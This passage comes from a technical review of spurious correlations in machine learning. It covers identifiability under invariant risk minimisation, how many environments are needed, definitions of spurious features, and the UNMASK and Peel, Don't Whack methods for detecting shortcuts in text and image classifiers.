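| A, feature 2 (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B, feature 1 (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B, feature 2 (core) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The features are independent given the label in both processes, so each combination of features and label has the same probability in both mixtures. For example, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples in both. Lin and colleagues also proved that for any dataset of this kind, a different process with different core features could have produced the same distribution.

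They then tested existing methods on two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, shape was the core feature and colour the spurious one, as in process A. The other reversed the roles, as in process B. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy, shape is core | Accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
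| Extra weight on a biased network's errors (Nam and colleagues) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environments guessed from a biased network | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation searches for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. It was the only method that worked on both datasets. The method that infers the environments did just as well on the first dataset, a standard benchmark, but because its built-in bias happens to be right for that dataset.

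### Information that breaks the tie

Environment labels can distinguish core features from spurious ones if the core feature's link with the label is the same everywhere and the spurious feature's link varies. In process A, feature 2's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while feature 1's is 0.5 in both. But a spurious feature that is equally predictive in every recorded environment will look like a core feature, as happened in Fomin's test that left out one dataset at a time.

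Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how different the environments must be. In their linear model, k of the d directions in the data are core. If the spurious features relate to the label identically in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core directions. If the differences between environments cover all the spurious directions, identification is almost always possible. That takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 for 20 features of which four are core, although fewer can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler way. Under further conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

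k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how far they differ. Halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

In simulations with 20 features, an algorithm found 20% of the core features when γ was 0.1, about what random guessing would give, and 100% when γ was 0.6. When γ is small, many wrong sets of features look almost as stable as the right one. Checking every possible set helps, and in one comparison it needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Zhou and colleagues also proved that, if a certain sparse search problem is hard, no fast algorithm can find the core direction in the worst cases, even with enough data to identify it.

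Unrecorded environments cannot be reliably guessed from the inputs and labels, because these alone do not show which correlations are spurious. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports the same impossibility for graph data, where two methods that inferred environments did worse than ordinary training. Lin and colleagues instead use side information, such as the date or location of each example. Their method divides the data so that a shared classifier does as badly as possible compared with classifiers fitted to each part. This helps only if the side information tracks changes in the spurious correlation but not in the core one.

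A few labelled examples from the setting where the predictor will be used can be strong evidence of which feature is core. Suppose the spurious feature becomes a coin flip there and the core feature stays as reliable as before. When c and s disagree, the label matches c 95% of the time if c is core, but only 10% of the time if s is core. One such example whose label matches c therefore multiplies the odds that c is core by 9.5, and three multiply them by about 860. In the training data, the label matches c on 68% of the examples where the features disagree, whichever feature is core, so those examples leave the odds unchanged. The calculation assumes that the new labels follow the intended task.

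An intervention means changing one feature and checking whether the label changes. This is rarely possible with photographs or text, because editing them does not produce a new label. Someone has to decide whether the old label still applies.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tests models that predict how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a given problem. Some algorithms use only the order of the scores they see, so stretching the scores without changing their order cannot affect the result, but it does change many of the features the models receive. On stretched problems, one model's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model limited to unaffected features stayed at 0.45. Stretching did not change the correct answers, so the fall must come from reliance on irrelevant information.

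A pretrained model can also indicate which of several equally predictive features is spurious. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a spurious feature was unrelated to the task in the pretraining data. The pretrained model therefore does not predict the correlation, which produces larger gradients during fine-tuning. These gradients identify the feature without supervision. The method would fail for a correlation that is also present in the pretraining data, as the one between gender and profession may be.

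### Spurious by cause and by purpose

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a third variable, without one variable causing the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Adding light at night would not change the tides, but a model could still predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

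Lin and colleagues define core features as the direct causes of the label. This definition fits poorly when the label causes the features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that the correlation in that case is not spurious, even though the features do not cause the label. In the chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, for example, the drain and the changes in the lung are both effects of the condition, so the direction of causation cannot distinguish the spurious feature from the core one.

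*Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. The drain is spurious by this definition, because a lung can collapse without one. But a hospital objects to the drain because it wants to find patients who have not yet been treated. If it wanted to check its treatment records instead, the drain would be the relevant feature.

Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that provides information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in use. In the two-feature example, s qualifies because it adds 0.115 bits. Under complete correlation, s would add nothing and would not qualify, even though a predictor could rely on it entirely.

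Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, only 12 (4%) used a causal definition of spurious correlation. The others mostly used criteria based on purpose: whether a correlation holds on new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or is one that a person would use (18%). Some papers used several of these criteria.

These criteria do not fully determine which correlations are spurious. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so a developer who wants one that generalises has to specify which datasets it should hold in. Relevance can also depend on the list of labels. In an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench, only the fish counts as relevant, because "tench" is a label and "angler" is not.

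Whether a correlation is spurious is a fact to discover under the causal definition, but partly a choice under the purpose-based one. The swap argument applies to both definitions, because the training data contain neither the causal structure nor the developer's purpose. The definition determines which correlations an estimate should count as spurious, but does not affect the measured correlation between a feature and the label.

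### Families that are too small or too large

Even a developer who knows exactly what counts as spurious can miss a feature that the chosen family cannot express. *UNMASK* searches for text patterns that fit in a single line of Python, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". On comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators recorded. A simpler search over single words returned only insults and covered none of the groups.

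Topic, style and implied meaning are hard to write as one-line rules. In the part of the RewardBench 2 preference data that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns predicted the preferred response. This result does not show whether that part has no shortcuts or only shortcuts that the method's rules cannot describe.

Very flexible families have the opposite problem. As Bell and Wang note, infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set. Suppose every photograph has a slightly different amount of sensor noise. A large enough family contains a predictor that makes no training errors by memorising the label for each noise value. If the labels are balanced, shuffling the noise values across photographs raises this predictor's error to about 50%, so the noise looks like an extremely important feature.

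Measuring loss on held-out photographs removes this predictor but not every meaningless one. Suppose 1% of images contain a speck of dust unrelated to the label. A rule that outputs c, but reverses its answer when there is dust, has an error of 5.9%, compared with 5% for the rule "c". It is near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.01 and disagrees with "c" on every dusty image.

A smaller tolerance would exclude this rule, but the tolerance has to be at least 0.05 to include the rule that outputs s. At 0.05, a predictor can reverse its answer whenever an irrelevant feature is present, as long as that feature appears in no more than 5.5% of images. A developer therefore needs to test whether a feature found through disagreement predicts the label at all.

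### Testing text patterns with *UNMASK*

*UNMASK* separates patterns that predict the label in a dataset from patterns that a trained classifier relies on, and applies this distinction to natural language inference.

1. A language model read batches from 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each with a Python rule.
2. Other steps repaired faulty rules and merged duplicates, leaving 172 patterns.
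3. A statistical test, repeated on separate examples, kept patterns that predicted a label. The method then selected the top ten.
4. The screening test described earlier looked for signs that the classifier relied on each pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrote sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. The Python rule confirmed the removal, and a second language model checked the meaning.
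6. The method counted a pattern as exploited if removing it significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than a set minimum.

The table shows all ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The correlation φ is calculated from the published frequencies, assuming balanced labels.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | φ | Drop in probability (points) | Exploited by |
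|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Implied | 3.18 | 0.25 | 13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| More than two words shared | Implied | 3.49 | 0.21 | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Implied | 3.08 | 0.21 | 11.4 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 0.21 | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 0.15 | 8.6 | BERT, RoBERTa |
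| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 0.13 | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 0.12 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "All" in one sentence, "nothing" in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | 0.08 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Every" in the premise, "never" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 0.07 | 7.4 | Neither |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 0.06 | 6.7 | BERT |

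The results were the same for three training seeds. The drops evidently come from BERT, since RoBERTa's were below three points for the three patterns that only BERT exploited.

*UNMASK* concludes that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance, because neither classifier exploited the pattern with the highest odds ratio. But the six patterns that both classifiers exploited have the six highest correlations (φ). The "every" and "never" pattern has a high odds ratio but a low correlation because it is rare, appearing in only about 20 of the 5,000 pairs. Its drop of 7.4 points was well above the three-point minimum, so it must have failed the significance test, which is weak evidence that BERT ignores it.

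On film reviews, neither dataset produced an exploited pattern, although words such as "stupid" and "superb" predicted the label with odds ratios of about 5. This is probably because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they left or added other words that expressed it. The paper describes the result as expected because words like "stupid" and "superb" express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect, but a classifier should rely on them for that reason.

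The opposite problem appears in the toxic comments, where both classifiers relied on all ten selected patterns. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, 66.8 points for BERT. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so many people would call it a core feature, and the test cannot show that relying on it is a mistake.

Each drop is also an upper limit on the effect of one pattern, because when several patterns occurred in the same text, the edits removed them together. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

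### Testing image features with *Peel, Don't Whack*

For each class, *Peel, Don't Whack* compares a "trouble" set of held-out images that a classifier gets wrong or barely gets right with a "history" set of training images that it classifies correctly and most confidently. On Waterbirds, 93% of the landbirds in the trouble set were on water, compared with none in the history set. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "landbirds in the trouble set are more likely to have a sea background". Another step discards hypotheses about the object itself, which introduces a judgement about which features are core.

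The method tests each suspected feature by removing it from history images or adding it to trouble images. It then measures the change in the classifier's margin, which is how strongly the classifier favours the class. A feature passes if this change is larger than that from an irrelevant edit.

The irrelevant edits first used for comparison, slight blurring and brightness changes, were too weak. The test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses it could check in the first round. It also accepted 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. History images have unusually high margins, so almost any large edit lowers their margins. With placebos as the comparison, the test accepted none of 64 further placebo edits and still accepted all 34 real ones. This check was added after the main results had been seen.

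Before the experiments, the author set a target of confirming the known shortcuts on at least four of five datasets, with at least half of the confirmed hypotheses naming a true shortcut. A list of keywords determined whether a hypothesis matched a known shortcut. Under the strict matching rule, the method succeeded on only two datasets and so missed the target. Under a more lenient rule, also fixed in advance, it succeeded on four. The difference came mostly from plurals, since the strict rule did not match "watermarks" to "watermark".

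Even the lenient result barely met the target. One of the four successes was on CelebA, where the shortcut is gender. The hypothesis confirmed there was that trouble images showed a beard more often. Two later runs with different seeds confirmed no hypothesis on CelebA.

Another version of the method did not use labels for the held-out images. Its trouble set contained images classified with low confidence and images on which a second classifier, trained from a different seed, disagreed. This version confirmed the same edits as the labelled version in all nine runs (three datasets with three seeds each). Two ordinary networks can therefore help find a shortcut, although networks with different seeds often share their errors. But the test was fairly easy because the method could choose from only three exact edits: changing the background, adding or removing a watermark, and changing a second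 object.

Results were weaker when an image generator made the edits. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, depending on the dataset, so if a generated edit has no effect on a classifier, the generator may have failed to change the feature. Retraining on generated edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.5% for exact edits and 74.1% for ordinary training.

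Whether a test detects a shortcut also depends on what it measures. With eight shortcuts planted in the same images, a test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, because when one shortcut was changed, the other seven kept the prediction the same. Measuring the margin instead revealed all eight.

In an ideal case, the change in margin also gives the strength of the correlation. Suppose a shortcut matches the label with probability ρ, its errors are independent of those of the other features, and a logistic model fits the data perfectly. Replacing the shortcut with a coin flip then changes the model's log odds by an average of

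Δ = ln( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

In the two-feature example, Δ for s is 2.20. Solving for ρ gives 90%, which implies the correct correlation of 0.8, even though changing s never changes the predicted label.

Real networks do not fit this ideal closely. On a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks, the measured values were 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. The formula converts these to match rates of 98.8% and 93.1%, but the true rates were 95% and 90%. The estimates put the two features in the right order, but they imply that 1.2% of images have a conflicting background, when the true share is 5%.
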